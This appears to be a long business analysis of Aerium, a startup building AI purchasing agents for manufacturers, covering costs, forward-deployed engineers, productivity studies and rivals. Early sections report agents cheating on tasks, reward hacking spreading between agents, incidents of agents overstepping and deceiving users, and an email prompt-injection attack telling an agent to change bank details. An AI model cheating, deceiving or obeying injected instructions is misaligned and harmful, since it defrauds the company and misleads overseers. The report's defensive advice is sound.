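Gemini 4 Neon is almost as consistent as GPT-6.2 Sol but cheated about seven times as often, so consistency doesn't guarantee honesty. These rates apply to Gray Swan's scenarios, and an agent updating delivery dates might cheat much less or more. But the differences are large enough that Aerium's customers should ask which model their agents run on, and ask again whenever it changes.

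Cheating can spread when several agents share their work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated as well. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% of agents cheated. A manufacturer whose agents learn from the change log should therefore hide rejected shortcuts from the agents but keep them on record for human auditors.

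Evidence from everyday use is weaker. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving, of which about 17% involve destructive actions and 3.4% severe harm. These are unverified complaints, collected partly from a site for programmers, and nobody knows how many uneventful tasks to compare them with. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a more selective catalogue by the AI evaluation group METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Of these, 25 involved both overstepping and some form of deception.

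### Malicious instructions in email

An agent that reads incoming email can mistake a stranger's text for its owner's instructions, because a language model receives both as one stream of text. In an attack called prompt injection, someone could send a message that looks like a delivery update but includes a line telling any AI system to change the supplier's bank details or forward a price list. Ordinary filters may miss the email because it needs no virus or suspicious link.

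Current models resist most attacks, but not all. Gray Swan runs public contests in which people try to break models' safeguards with prompt injection and other methods. In the November 2026 contest, 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts succeeded, ranging from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If each malicious email independently had a 0.3% chance of success, an attacker who sent 50 would have a 14% chance of succeeding at least once. At 2.8%, the chance would be 76%.

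A company should therefore assume that an attack will eventually work and limit what it can achieve. The bushing agent needs to read purchase orders and propose new delivery dates. It doesn't need to see payroll, edit bank details or write to addresses that aren't already on file, so its login shouldn't allow any of these. The company can also have one model read the email and pass on only an order number and a date. An instruction to forward a price list won't fit in a date field, but a false date will. A person should therefore still confirm important changes with the supplier through a known contact.

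Spending limits should cover both single orders and daily totals, or an attacker could split a large purchase into small ones. The software has to enforce approval in a way the agent can't bypass, because a malicious email could override an instruction telling the model to ask first. The approval screen should show the buyer the original email beside the proposed change. Mistakes are easier to reverse if the system holds outgoing messages for a few minutes and keeps the previous version of every record.

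Stricter limits apply when AI is used with machinery. In December 2025, cyber security agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada and other countries published joint principles for using AI with control systems, the hardware and software that run machines and industrial processes in real time. The agencies call for human oversight and for systems that fail safely when the AI is wrong. Aerium has so far described only work with business records, so its agents would have no obvious need to change a machine's settings.

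### Would agents replace buyers and planners?

Trotman told BetaKit that Aerium doesn't aim to replace people's work. Automating tasks can still reduce the number of people a company needs. Suppose five buyers each work 40 hours a week and spend 12 of them chasing late orders. If an agent takes over most of the chasing and reduces those 12 hours to four, spent on reviews and difficult cases, the team saves 40 hours a week. Four buyers could then do the work of five.

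The company could dismiss a buyer, leave a post empty when someone retires, or keep all five buyers and handle 25% more orders. Trotman describes retiring staff and stretched capacity, which fits the second and third options. Leaving the post empty means no current employee loses a job, but one fewer job is open to applicants.

How much work agents eliminate also depends on how reliable they are. If a ten-minute review costs $10, a buyer's time costs $60 an hour, and a task that takes the buyer half an hour costs $30. An agent's attempt costs about $5, based on ERP-Bench's figures for code, and the review adds $10. If the buyer has to redo every failed task, the agent saves money only when it succeeds more than half the time. In ERP-Bench, agents followed all the rules 25.9% of the time on average. At that rate, using them would have cost more than leaving the work to the buyer. As agents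 improve, the incentive to employ fewer buyers grows.

Long and colleagues expect agents to take over routine decisions while supply-chain managers become strategists. Their experiment can't test this, because agents filled all four ordering roles and no managers worked alongside them. A company may also need far fewer strategists than it once needed buyers.

Rana and Ivanov cite a US government projection of about 58,700 openings a year for purchasing managers, buyers and purchasing agents through 2034. This only weakly supports Trotman, because openings include jobs left by people who retire or change occupation, so even a shrinking field can have many. High turnover also makes it easier for companies to cut jobs without layoffs.

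The effect on junior staff could eventually hurt the companies too. A new buyer learns which suppliers run late by chasing their orders. If agents do all the chasing, the company will have fewer people with the experience to notice that a proposed date is wrong. The company could avoid this by having trainees work through some cases before they see the agent's answer, though this would use up some of the time it hoped to save.

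## Installing the software and measuring the gain

An agent can't follow up with a supplier until someone has connected it to the company's records and the buyers have agreed to rely on it. Aerium plans to hire forward-deployed engineers to do this work, and its profits will depend heavily on how many weeks they spend on each customer. Renewals will depend on how much customers' operations improve.

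### From the first visit to daily use

At the transformer company, an engineer might start by spending a few days watching how the buyer, the planner and the salesperson each deal with a late part. The engineer would learn from this that the planner adds two weeks to one supplier's dates. The engineer and the company then choose one problem, such as late bushings, and record how often it happens now.

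Getting access to the ERP system and the buyers' mailboxes can take longer than writing code, because the IT department and senior managers have to approve it. The engineer then connects the ERP system, works out what the company's own fields and abbreviations mean, and runs the record matching, while a buyer decides whether doubtful pairs match.

For the next few weeks the software could run in the background, flagging orders it predicts will be late. The buyers work as usual, and the engineer compares the alerts with what happens. If the alerts are good enough, the buyers start using them, and the company can later let an agent draft messages or change dates. The engineer comes back when a supplier changes its spreadsheet or an ERP upgrade breaks the connection.

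Georgia Southern University's *What Is a Forward Deployed Engineer?* (2026) quotes an engineer who describes the job as consultant, product manager and software engineer in one. Fourth Age's *What is a Forward Deployed Engineer, Anyway?* distinguishes the job from that of consultants, who may present a strategy and leave, and IT contractors, who build to someone else's plan. A forward-deployed engineer stays until the customer gets a result and reports the software's shortcomings to its developers. Fourth Age sells this kind of work, so it has a reason to praise it, but these reports are probably valuable to Aerium, which has had only a handful of customers to learn from.

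### Where the practice came from

The job title "forward deployed engineer" comes from Palantir, an American data-analysis company founded in 2003 to build software for intelligence agencies. Its early engineers often worked beside users at military bases and on ships. Fourth Age dates the title to about two decades ago, while University of Kentucky's *Forward Deployed Engineer Interview* (2026) dates the role to around 2009.

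*Forward-deployed Job Titles* (Hollands, 2026) gives the year as 2011 and tells a less heroic story, in which Palantir gave a grander title to its solutions and integration engineers, whose jobs typically had low status. A Palantir engineer of 14 years disagrees in *Who are Palantir FDEs?*, a discussion on the company's forum, and says that Palantir has built its products by working closely with customers since the early days. Both accounts could be true, but the second would matter more to Aerium's investors, because a new title doesn't make later installations cheaper.

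*Palantir Shows Its Cards* (Simply Statistics, 2020) argued that fitting software to a customer is expensive because people have to do it and little of the work carries over to the next customer. Palantir would become profitable only if it cut that cost a lot, and in 2020 it was still unclear whether it would.

Palantir's *Registration Statement on Form S-1*, filed for its stock-market listing that year, reports that the average time needed to install the software and start work with a customer had fallen more than five-fold in a year, to 14 days. Installations also needed fewer engineers. But the filing also warns investors about a "lengthy implementation process", so the 14 days presumably don't include getting a whole organization to use the software.

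Palantir's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, was 67% in 2019 and 72% in the first half of 2020. The company still lost $580 million in 2019, 16 years after its founding. Simply Statistics' doubts now look too pessimistic, since Palantir's latest quarterly revenue was $1.94 billion, up 93% in a year (Fore, 2026, *One of the fastest-growing jobs in Silicon Valley*). But the average Palantir customer already paid $5.6 million in 2019. A metal-parts maker is unlikely to pay Aerium nearly that much, so Aerium has to bring its costs down much sooner than Palantir did.

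### What an installation costs

If an engineer costs $200,000 a year and completes four installations, each one costs $50,000. Suppose that Aerium charges a customer $60,000 a year and spends $20,000 a year serving it, half on computing and AI models and half on 5% of an engineer's time. (These prices and costs are invented.) The customer then contributes $40,000 a year towards the cost of installation, and

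months to recover the cost = 12 × installation cost / (annual fee − annual running cost)

| Installations per engineer per year | Cost of each | Months to recover it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $100,000 | 30 |
| 4 | $50,000 | 15 |
| 8 | $25,000 | 7.5 |
| 12 | $16,667 | 5 |

Growth uses up cash under this arrangement, since ten new customers in a year would cost $500,000 to install before they had paid much. On the earlier estimates, a team of eight would have to start looking for its next investment about 17 months after July 2026. At four installations a year, only customers installed in the first two of those months would have covered their costs by then.

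Supporting existing customers also limits new installations. If each customer takes 5% of an engineer's time, 20 customers take all of it.

Aerium could charge separately for installation. That would solve the cash problem, but a manufacturer would have to pay $50,000 before seeing any benefit, and Aerium would earn part of its income from its engineers' hours, as a consultancy does.

The $200,000 is a reasonable round number for an American engineer. Fore reports a median advertised salary of more than $188,000 for these jobs, before payroll taxes and benefits, compared with about $145,000 for other software engineers. Salaries in Toronto are generally lower.

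### Which work carries over to the next customer

The easiest parts to reuse are the connection to a widely used ERP system and the programs that read emails, compare records and ask a buyer for approval. Aerium has to work out afresh what each customer's part numbers mean, who may see which prices, and how the planner adjusts delivery dates. A delay model trained on one customer's orders might help with the next, but the first customer's contract may not allow Aerium to use the data that way.

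The table gives one hypothetical breakdown of the 13 weeks that an engineer has for each of four installations a year.

| Weeks of work | First customer | Next customer, same ERP system | Next customer, different ERP system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting the ERP system | 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Reading emails and spreadsheets | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Matching parts and suppliers | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Running in the background | 2 | 2 | 2 |
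| Training and adjustments | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 13 | 8.5 | 11 |
| Cost | $50,000 | $33,000 | $42,000 |

Choosing customers with the same ERP system would save Aerium about $9,000 on each installation. Choosing similar businesses would probably save more, but its target market looks rather broad. A specialty chemicals maker tracks batches and expiry dates, a machine builder tracks thousands of parts for a single order, and a distributor may not manufacture anything.

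AI coding tools could shorten the programming further, but they would do less to shorten the weeks of background running or the wait for an IT department to review an access request.

No sharp line separates software companies from consultancies. Fourth Age's test is whether revenue can grow without a matching increase in hours, which it credits Palantir with achieving. By that test, Aerium would be a consultancy if its tenth installation took as long as its first, even if it charged an annual subscription. The job title "forward deployed engineer" doesn't distinguish the two, because Deloitte, a consultancy, also uses it in its job advertisement, *Palantir Forward Deployed Engineer*.

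### AI developers offer the same help

The companies that make AI models have adopted Palantir's approach. In 2025 The Information reported that OpenAI was charging at least $10 million for customized work by its own engineers. By September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta were all advertising for forward-deployed engineers, according to Fore. Employers posted more than ten times as many openings for the role in the first eight months of 2026 as they had a year earlier.

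A $10 million contract easily covers the cost of several engineers, but a small foundry can't pay nearly that much. This leaves room for a company like Aerium, at least until the large developers find a cheaper way to serve small manufacturers. Aerium also has to compete with those developers for engineers. Some of these jobs at Anthropic pay up to $400,000, and hiring at that salary would double the cost of each installation to $100,000.

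### Early losses in American factories

The best evidence on what happens to manufacturers after they adopt AI comes from McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*. They worked with the US Census Bureau, which surveyed factory managers about their use of AI in 2021, covering technologies such as machine vision and six kinds of work, including production scheduling, logistics and sales forecasting. About 23% of plants used some AI. The researchers combined the answers into an index of each plant's AI use and compared plants or firms one standard deviation apart on it.

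| Comparison | Sample | Result of using more AI |
|---|---|---|
| Similar plants in 2021 | About 28,500 plants | Productivity 1.3% lower |
| Plants whose AI use depended on expertise, 2021 | About 3% of those plants | Productivity 44% lower |
| The same firms in 2012 and 2017 | About 55,000 firms | Productivity about 2% lower |
| Growth from 2017 to 2021 | About 55,000 firms | Employment growth 0.8 points higher, growth in output per worker 0.3 points higher |

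In the first three rows, productivity means output relative to workers, equipment and other inputs. McElheran and colleagues call the pattern a J-curve because performance dips before it improves. At the plants measured for the 44% figure, adopting AI also led to more half-finished goods in stock, more robots and more job losses.

The later gains are much smaller than the early losses. The two are measured differently, so one can't be subtracted from the other, but nothing here shows that the average firm had made up its losses by 2021. The growth figures also leave out firms that closed, which probably makes them look better. McElheran and colleagues can't tell when the benefits overtake the costs, partly because they don't know what year each firm adopted AI.

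### How far to trust the 44% figure

The 1.3% figure comes from comparing plants with similar size, equipment, management practices and education levels. Plants that choose AI may still differ from the others in ways the survey missed. So the researchers looked for what economists call an instrument, something that affects whether a plant uses AI but has no other effect on its productivity. They used whether the manager had named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier.

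Plants where the manager hadn't named it scored 0.0827 standard deviations higher on the AI index, and their output per worker was 0.0639 lower on a logarithmic scale (about 6%). If AI is the only reason for the lower output, then

effect of one standard deviation more AI = −0.0639 / 0.0827 ≈ −0.77

On that scale, −0.77 is a fall of about 54% in output per worker. The 44% in the table also accounts for the plants' equipment.

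Dividing by such a small number magnifies any flaw in the assumption. If something other than AI caused 0.03 of the 0.0639, the estimated fall in output per worker would be 34% instead of 54%. The survey answers give some reason for doubt. The shares of managers naming each barrier add up to almost exactly 100%, which suggests each manager picked only one. If so, a manager who picked cost, as 43% did, would count as having no shortage of expertise even if nobody at the plant knew anything about AI.

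McElheran and colleagues ran a sensible check on their assumption that expertise affects productivity only through AI. Expertise didn't predict AI use among plants that make small custom batches, or among firms with a single plant. It didn't predict productivity in those groups either, as the assumption implies. This supports the assumption but doesn't prove it.

The researchers have also become more cautious about claiming cause and effect. The abstract of an earlier version of *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* refers to "causal evidence" of the J-curve. By December 2025 they wrote that they weren't aiming for definitive causal estimates from the instrument, although their conclusion still says early adoption "robustly causes" losses. A small average loss in the first years seems likely. The 44% applies at most to a narrow group of plants that were less digitized than average.

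### What this implies for Aerium's customers

The study covers AI from before the current language models, and much of it ran machines or inspected products. Software that reads purchase orders shouldn't stop a production line, so the dip may be shallower. But the buyers will spend time on alerts and doubtful matches before they see any benefit.

Older plants did worst. Using more AI led plants at least 25 years old to drop useful management habits, such as reviewing performance figures with ordinary workers and making sure they knew the production targets. McElheran and colleagues estimate that this could explain about half of the older plants' losses. The use of whiteboards in the car plant Levitt and colleagues studied was a habit of this kind. A manufacturer that cancels the weekly meeting between its planner and its buyers because the software now shows everyone the dates could lose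 more than it gains.

"AI isn't plug-and-play," McElheran told MIT Sloan, adding that the friction is greatest for established firms. This is awkward for Aerium, since a company worried about retiring staff is likely to be old. A good forward-deployed engineer could reduce the friction by finding out which habits are worth keeping.

### How many manufacturers use AI now

In Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026), 19.2% of businesses reported using AI to produce goods or deliver services in the year before the spring 2026 survey, about triple the 6.1% in 2024. Manufacturing was in neither the top three industries nor the bottom three, so its share was between 9.2% and 32.4%. The share in wholesale trade, which includes many distributors, was only 7.9%.

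Some of these figures are encouraging for a vendor that brings its own engineers. A lack of skilled workers limited AI use at 12.0% of manufacturers. Among AI users with at least 100 employees, 30.2% had used outside consultants or vendors. But businesses more than 20 years old were the least likely to use AI, at 15.0%, and 40% of all businesses thought AI wasn't relevant to them.

A similar share of American businesses use AI, between 17% and 20% according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Surveys of workers show much higher use. According to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (2026), 47.7% of American manufacturing workers used generative AI for work in the second quarter of 2026, up from 35.0% a year earlier. That survey counts a purchasing employee who asks a chatbot to polish an email as a user,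 while her employer may accurately report that it doesn't use AI to make transformers.

Adoption figures can't show whether AI makes firms more productive. In *Artificial intelligence adoption and productivity in Canadian firms*, Li and Liu (2026) link several rounds of a Canadian technology survey to business records so that they can study AI use and output per worker in the same firms. Their underlying study is about "complementary capabilities", the other strengths a firm needs to use AI. These make the comparison difficult, because a firm with good data and skilled staff is likely to be more productive than its competitors with or without AI.

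### Do 95% of AI pilots fail?

In the summer of 2025, Project NANDA, an MIT group that works on networks of AI agents, published a much gloomier number. Its paper, *The GenAI Divide*, reported that 95% of organizations were getting no return from generative AI, and news coverage turned this into a claim that 95% of corporate pilots fail.

The report drew on interviews with 52 organizations, a survey of 153 senior leaders at industry conferences, and a review of more than 300 publicly disclosed projects. None of these is a random sample. For AI tools built for a specific task, which are the closest to Aerium's product, it found that 60% of organizations had looked into one, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put one into successful use. The 95% therefore includes organizations that never ran a pilot. Among those that did, the success rate was

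5% / 20% = 25%

A success rate of one in four is still poor, but it is much higher than 5%. If the percentages come from the 52 interviews, 5% is only two or three organizations, and one more success would change the result noticeably.

The report defined success as a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit that users or executives had noticed, so a tool that saved each buyer an hour a week might not qualify. It also measured returns six months after the pilot, which could be too early if McElheran and colleagues are right about the initial dip.

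It also found that projects with outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time, compared with 33% for tools that organizations built themselves, which is favorable to Aerium. But both figures are hard to reconcile with a 95% failure rate, so they deserve the same caution.

### Why activity is a poor measure

Asking for measurable results doesn't help much if a company measures the wrong thing. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match. Measuring only coding activity would have overstated the gain in output.

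The same could happen in a purchasing department. An agent can send three times as many messages to suppliers, but a foundry with one furnace won't pour castings any faster. If paperwork takes two days of a 100-day order and an agent makes it ten times faster, the order takes 98.2 days. The number of customers who get their orders on time is therefore a better measure of Aerium's value than the number of messages sent or alerts cleared.

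### A trial that could settle the question

A manufacturer could measure the gain more fairly by installing the software at several plants on staggered, randomly chosen dates, so that the plants still waiting show what would have happened without it. Comparing one plant before and after installation isn't enough, because late deliveries might fall for another reason, such as the end of a port strike.

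| | Months 1–6 | Months 7–12 | Months 13–18 | Months 19–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plants 1–3 | Without | With | With | With |
| Plants 4–6 | Without | Without | With | With |
| Plants 7–9 | Without | Without | Without | With |

Suppose that late orders at plants 1–3 fall from 20% in the first six months to 14% in the next six, while at the other six plants they fall from 18% to 15%. Then

effect of the software = (14 − 20) − (15 − 18) = −3 percentage points

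The software gets credit for only half of the six-point improvement. Each plant should measure lateness from the first date it promised the customer, so that changing the dates can't improve the score.

The plants should also measure stock, staff hours and total cost, because an increase in any of them can cancel out the gain. Suppose a plant ships 2,000 orders a year and each late order costs it $1,500. If the share of late orders falls by three percentage points, the plant has 60 fewer late orders and saves $90,000. The software costs $60,000, and in the first year staff spend 400 more hours on installation and alerts than they save, which costs $24,000 at $60 an hour. The plant is $6,000 better off. But if it reduced late orders partly by holding $200,000 more stock, at a typical carrying cost of 20% a year, it is $34,000 worse off.

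To have an 80% chance of telling a fall from 18% to 15% apart from luck, a simple comparison needs about 2,450 orders with the software and as many without, if the orders are independent. The trial would need more because orders at the same plant are not independent, since one late supplier can delay dozens of them.

Adding plants improves the measurement more than adding orders from the same plant. Three plants starting one at a time can follow only six sequences. Even if the software did nothing, the sequence that made it look best would come up by chance one time in six. Nine plants starting in groups of three have 1,680 possible schedules, which makes such a coincidence much less likely.

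Aerium probably has too few customers to do this alone, but such a group of manufacturers already exists. Friesen reported in *What AI has to prove on the aerospace factory floor* (August 2026) that nine manufacturers on the Canadian Prairies would test AI in live operations, sharing the cost with Canadian Manufacturers & Exporters and a company called Mode40. Staggering the starting dates in a project like that would add little to its cost.

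Separate companies would also make better test sites than nine plants of one company. McElheran and colleagues estimated large productivity gains at plants that hadn't adopted AI but belonged to firms that used it elsewhere. If the plants waiting for the software benefit too, the trial will understate its effect.

A forward-deployed engineer also makes the results harder to interpret, because someone who spends three months asking why orders are late may fix several causes without any software. The trial could give the waiting plants a shorter visit from an engineer and a shared spreadsheet of delivery dates, and test whether the software does better. It should also continue for at least six months after the engineer leaves the last plant, and count the engineer's hours as a cost even if the vendor doesn't charge for them. A startup can give those hours away while it has investors' money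 to spend, but later customers will have to pay for them.

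## What becoming the next Siemens would require

Trotman told BetaKit that Siemens, Honeywell and Emerson have become "an operating layer" for industrial manufacturers and distributors. "We essentially want to be the next evolution of that," he said. All three sell equipment that controls machines, while Aerium has described only software that works with business records. He probably means the role these companies play in their customers' daily work more than their products.

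### Business records and control systems

ISA-95, a standard from the International Society of Automation, divides a manufacturer's activities into five levels. The transformer company works at all of them. For example, it dries each transformer's windings in an oven before final assembly, because moisture weakens their paper insulation.

| Level | Activity | Example | Usual timescale |
|---|---|---|---|
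| 4 | Business planning | Ordering bushings and promising the utility a date | Days to months |
| 3 | Production management | Deciding which transformer goes into the oven next | Minutes to days |
| 2 | Monitoring and control | Holding the oven at the right temperature | Under a second to hours |
| 1 | Sensing and adjusting | Reading a thermometer, opening a heating valve | Milliseconds to seconds |
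| 0 | The physical process | Water leaving the insulation | Continuous |

Orders, invoices, supplier emails and the late-bushing problem all belong to Level 4. The planner's spreadsheet may extend into Level 3. Aerium could go further into Level 3 by reading production schedules and test results, which would help it predict when a transformer will be ready to ship.

The levels need very different software. An agent that takes ten seconds to work out a delivery date is fast enough for a buyer but too slow to control a valve that needs adjusting several times a second. The buyer can go back to the inbox if Aerium's software fails for an afternoon, but the company could lose a set of windings that took weeks to make if the oven's control system fails.

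ISA-95 classifies activities rather than companies, and the large vendors work at several of its levels. Siemens sells production-management software, and in 2021 it paid $700 million for Supplyframe, whose software tracks the prices and availability of electronic parts. That software is close to the "supply chain intelligence" in F4's description of Aerium. But SAP, the German ERP vendor, comes closest to an operating layer for business records, so "the next SAP" would describe what Aerium is trying to build more accurately.

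### How the three companies gained their position

Siemens started in 1847 as a telegraph maker and has sold factory controllers under the Simatic name since the late 1950s. Honeywell traces its origins to an 1885 device for regulating furnaces. In 1975 it introduced the TDC 2000, one of the first distributed control systems, which controlled a refinery or chemical plant with many small computers instead of one large one.

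Emerson dates to 1890, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *EMR Archives*, and first made electric motors and fans. It built much of its plant control business through acquisitions, buying the instrument maker Rosemount in 1976 and the valve maker Fisher Controls in 1992. It launched its own control system, DeltaV, in 1996.

A control system brings in decades of further sales, because the plant needs spare parts, repairs, training and upgrades. Holloway (2026), in *Emerson Electric Q4 earnings beat as orders jump 14%*, reports that Emerson had $8.2 billion in unfilled orders, excluding its AspenTech software business. That is about five months of the whole company's sales.

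Much of the engineering software came later, through acquisitions. In 2007 Siemens paid $3.5 billion for UGS, which made software for designing products and planning how to manufacture them. Siemens' *Earnings Release and Financial Results Q4 FY 2025* (2025) presents the more recent purchases of Altair and Dotmatics as a way to expand in software and AI. Emerson bought a majority of AspenTech in 2022 and the rest in 2025. AspenTech's software helps refineries and chemical plants run more efficiently.

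Even so, Emerson gets most of its revenue from equipment and services. Its software contracts were worth $1.56 billion a year at the end of fiscal 2025, according to the *EMR Q4 2025 Earnings Call*, equal to about 9% of that year's sales. Emerson became important to its customers by selling them physical equipment, which Aerium doesn't sell.

### Why customers rarely replace a control system

Suppose a specialty chemicals plant has 2,000 connections between its control system and its sensors, pumps and valves. To change suppliers, engineers have to move every connection to the new system and rewrite control logic that their predecessors adjusted for 20 years, perhaps without writing down why. If each connection has a 99.9% chance of being right, and errors are independent, then

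chance that all 2,000 are right = 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 14%

The engineers therefore have to test every one. At 15 minutes each, that takes 500 hours, or just over five days for four teams working around the clock. A mistake they miss could keep a pump running when the pressure gets too high.

If switching suppliers stops the plant for 12 days and each day costs $100,000 in lost production, the plant loses $1.2 million. A 30% discount on a rival's $2 million system saves only $600,000. The plant would need another reason to switch, unless most of the work fits into a shutdown it has already planned. The existing supplier can often upgrade the old system one section at a time.

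Morningstar's *EMR* gives Emerson's process automation equipment a "wide moat" rating, meaning Morningstar expects its competitive advantage to last at least 20 years. Much of that advantage probably comes from how hard it is for customers to switch.

Aerium's customers can leave much more easily. At the invented price of $60,000 a year from the installation example, a customer who switched to a similar $20,000-a-year tool from an ERP vendor would save $40,000 a year. If the move took $50,000 of staff time, the customer would recover that cost in 15 months, and production wouldn't have to stop. This also makes it easier for a manufacturer to try Aerium.

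Manufacturers would find it harder to leave Aerium as it accumulated their matched part numbers, their planners' rules and a history of corrected mistakes. But a careful manufacturer will insist on a contract that lets it export all of this so that it can still switch.

### The three companies in late 2026

Siemens had revenue of €83.4 billion in the year to September 2026, up 5.6%, according to Jornal Económico's *Lucro da Siemens cai 11,8% para 8.488 milhões de euros* (2026). That figure includes its medical equipment subsidiary, Siemens Healthineers. Siemens plans to give just over half of its Healthineers stake to its own shareholders, probably in April or May 2027, according to trend.at's *Siemens setzt nach Rekordjahr neue Ziele* (2026).

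Honeywell has gone further and split itself up. It spun off its advanced materials business in October 2025, as planned (Honeywell, 2025), and its aerospace business on 29 June 2026 (Honeywell Aerospace, 2026). The remaining company, Honeywell Technologies, focuses on automation and expects 2026 sales of $20.0 billion to $20.1 billion, according to the German news report *Ohne Aerospace-Sparte*. Emerson's four quarterly figures in Holloway's article add up to about $19.0 billion for the year to September 2026.

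Siemens's and Honeywell's automation businesses are mostly growing. Siemens's industrial businesses made a record profit of €13.3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Siemens Posts Record Industrial Profit, Sees 9% to 11% Revenue Growth* (2026). 24/7 Wall St.'s *Honeywell Technologies Q3 2026* (2026) reports that Honeywell's revenue from automating refineries, gas plants and similar sites rose 16% in the third quarter. Its Industrial Automation revenue fell 23% after customers postponed installing meters and Honeywell sold part of the business.

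All three companies are adding AI. In November 2025 Siemens committed more than €1 billion over three years to its AI products and reported having 1,500 AI experts. At the November 2026 exchange rate, that spending would equal Aerium's seed round about every two and a half days. Siemens also aims to double its digital revenue by 2030, which requires growth of about 15% a year. Siemens' *Press Call Q3 FY2026* (2026) reports 18% growth for the first nine months of the fiscal year.

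In January 2026, Siemens and the chipmaker Nvidia announced they would build an "industrial AI operating system". It would combine Siemens's factory software and equipment with Nvidia's chips, AI models and simulation tools, so that a manufacturer could test a change on a simulated factory before making it in the real one. They chose Siemens's electronics factory in Erlangen, Germany, as the first site. The plan extends from product design to supply chains, which suggests Siemens intends to expand into Aerium's market.

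Honeywell agreed in 2024 to connect Google's Gemini models to data in Forge, its industrial software. Emerson offers Nigel, an AI assistant for engineers who use its product-testing software. These tools mostly serve engineers and plant operators, and would be of little help today to a buyer dealing with a late part.

### Who else could do Aerium's job

The most immediate threat may come from ERP vendors, because they already hold the official records. In October 2024 Microsoft announced an agent for its ERP system, Dynamics 365, to confirm deliveries with suppliers and head off delays. Y Combinator's *Korso*, a launch announcement for a startup that builds agents for manufacturers, was therefore too sweeping when it dismissed ERP vendors' AI for answering questions without carrying out tasks. Microsoft also makes Excel and Outlook, so many of the spreadsheets and emails Trotman complains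 about are already in its products.

SAP has AI agents too, and Palantir sells manufacturers a platform, Warp Speed, that it calls a manufacturing operating system. Palantir already sends engineers to work with customers and has far more money for this than Aerium, though it may not be interested in small manufacturers.

Several startups offer something closer to Aerium's product. The table gives the vendors' own claims, and none of them has published evidence for these. Y Combinator normally invests $500,000 in each company it accepts, so the first four have probably raised at least that much.

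| Startup | Main source of data | Money raised | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korso | ERP systems, email | Probably $500,000 or more | A new agent takes hours to set up, compared with months for custom code |
| Walter | ERP screens, Teams, email | Probably $500,000 or more | A purchase order takes seconds, down from 15 minutes |
| Lumari | ERP systems, email, Slack, Excel | Probably $500,000 or more | Purchasing takes less time |
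| Mandel AI | Email, ERP systems | Probably $500,000 or more | Each team member saves over 20 hours a week |
| Maneva | Factory cameras | $38.4 million USD | Total output rises by up to 10% |
| Symx.ai | Equipment on mining trucks | $8 million USD in equity | A partnership will add about 45 sites in under a year |

Korso and Aerium make opposite assumptions about how well customers can describe their own work. Korso says in its announcement that everyone on a purchasing team could write down the exact steps of each task, so a customer can describe the work in plain English and have an agent running within hours. Trotman says important information is in employees' heads. If Korso is right, Aerium's forward-deployed engineers are an expensive way to collect what customers could type themselves. The planner's two-week allowance is a reason to doubt Korso, since she might not think to mention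 it. Lumari, which was founded in 2025 and has five employees, is closer to Aerium's view. Y Combinator's *Lumari* says the company adapts its agents to each customer's processes.

Walter's agent logs in to the ERP system and uses the same screens as an employee, rather than connecting through the API. Keller and Postulka argue in *Walter* that this removes the need for an integration project, and they expect the ERP system eventually to become only a database that the agent works in. This is a clever way to get started with old software. But in ERP-Bench, Claude Opus 4.7 cost $32.71 a task when it worked from screenshots, about six times as much as when it used code, while a purchase order that takes a buyer 15 minutes costs only $15 in labor. Entering one order is much simpler than an ERP-Bench task, so Walter's costs should be lower, but a customer with thousands of orders may still prefer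 an API connection.

Y Combinator's *Mandel AI* describes agents that email suppliers for updates and extract new dates and prices from their replies, which is what the transformer company needed in March. The startup says it has handled more than $50 million in material purchases and 40,000 email threads. Those figures measure how much work passed through the software, not how much money anyone saved. The claimed 20 hours a week is half a normal working week, so it could apply only to someone who spends most of the week chasing suppliers.

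Canada has better-funded startups in the same field. Axya raised $17 million (presumably Canadian) to modernize manufacturers' purchasing, according to BetaKit. Maneva, also from Toronto, connects to factories' existing cameras and uses AI to spot defects, hazards and slow production. *Maneva raises $27-million USD Series A to expand AI vision in manufacturing* (Cole, 2026) notes that it also measures workers' productivity, which could make employees less receptive to it. Maneva collects data that no ERP vendor has, whereas Aerium organizes records that other companies' software already stores.

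General-purpose agents are the cheapest alternative. On 2 December 2026 OpenAI opened its personal agents, Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month, according to Fortune. They can send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. Subscriptions for five buyers would cost $1,200 a year, a fiftieth of Aerium's hypothetical fee. One of these agents could have read the supplier's email and drafted a reply for the buyer. But the salesperson's agent, connected only to her own accounts, would still have found the 1 April date in the ERP system and reassured the utility. Bringing those records together and controlling who can see and change them would have to be worth the other $58,800 to Aerium's customer.

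| Rivals | Data they can reach | Product | Funding | Route to customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens, Honeywell, Emerson | Machines and plant software, especially their own | Control systems, engineering software, AI assistants | Annual sales of $19 billion or more each | Plants that already use their equipment |
| SAP, Microsoft, Palantir | ERP records, office files or a central data store | ERP systems and data platforms with AI agents | Large existing businesses | Existing customers; Palantir's engineers |
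| Startups like Aerium | Whatever the customer connects | Agents for purchasing and other office work | Mostly small investments | Direct sales, investors' contacts |
| OpenAI's Dots | One user's accounts | A personal agent | OpenAI's subscriptions and investors | Individual subscriptions |

### Where a small company has an advantage

Aerium has no ERP system or control equipment to protect. A manufacturer that has bought two competitors may run SAP in one factory, Oracle in another and a 20-year-old program in the third. SAP would prefer that customer to move everything to SAP, but Aerium can connect to all three systems and leave them in place. This is a good argument, but every startup in the table could make it, and Korso already lists five ERP systems that its agents work with.

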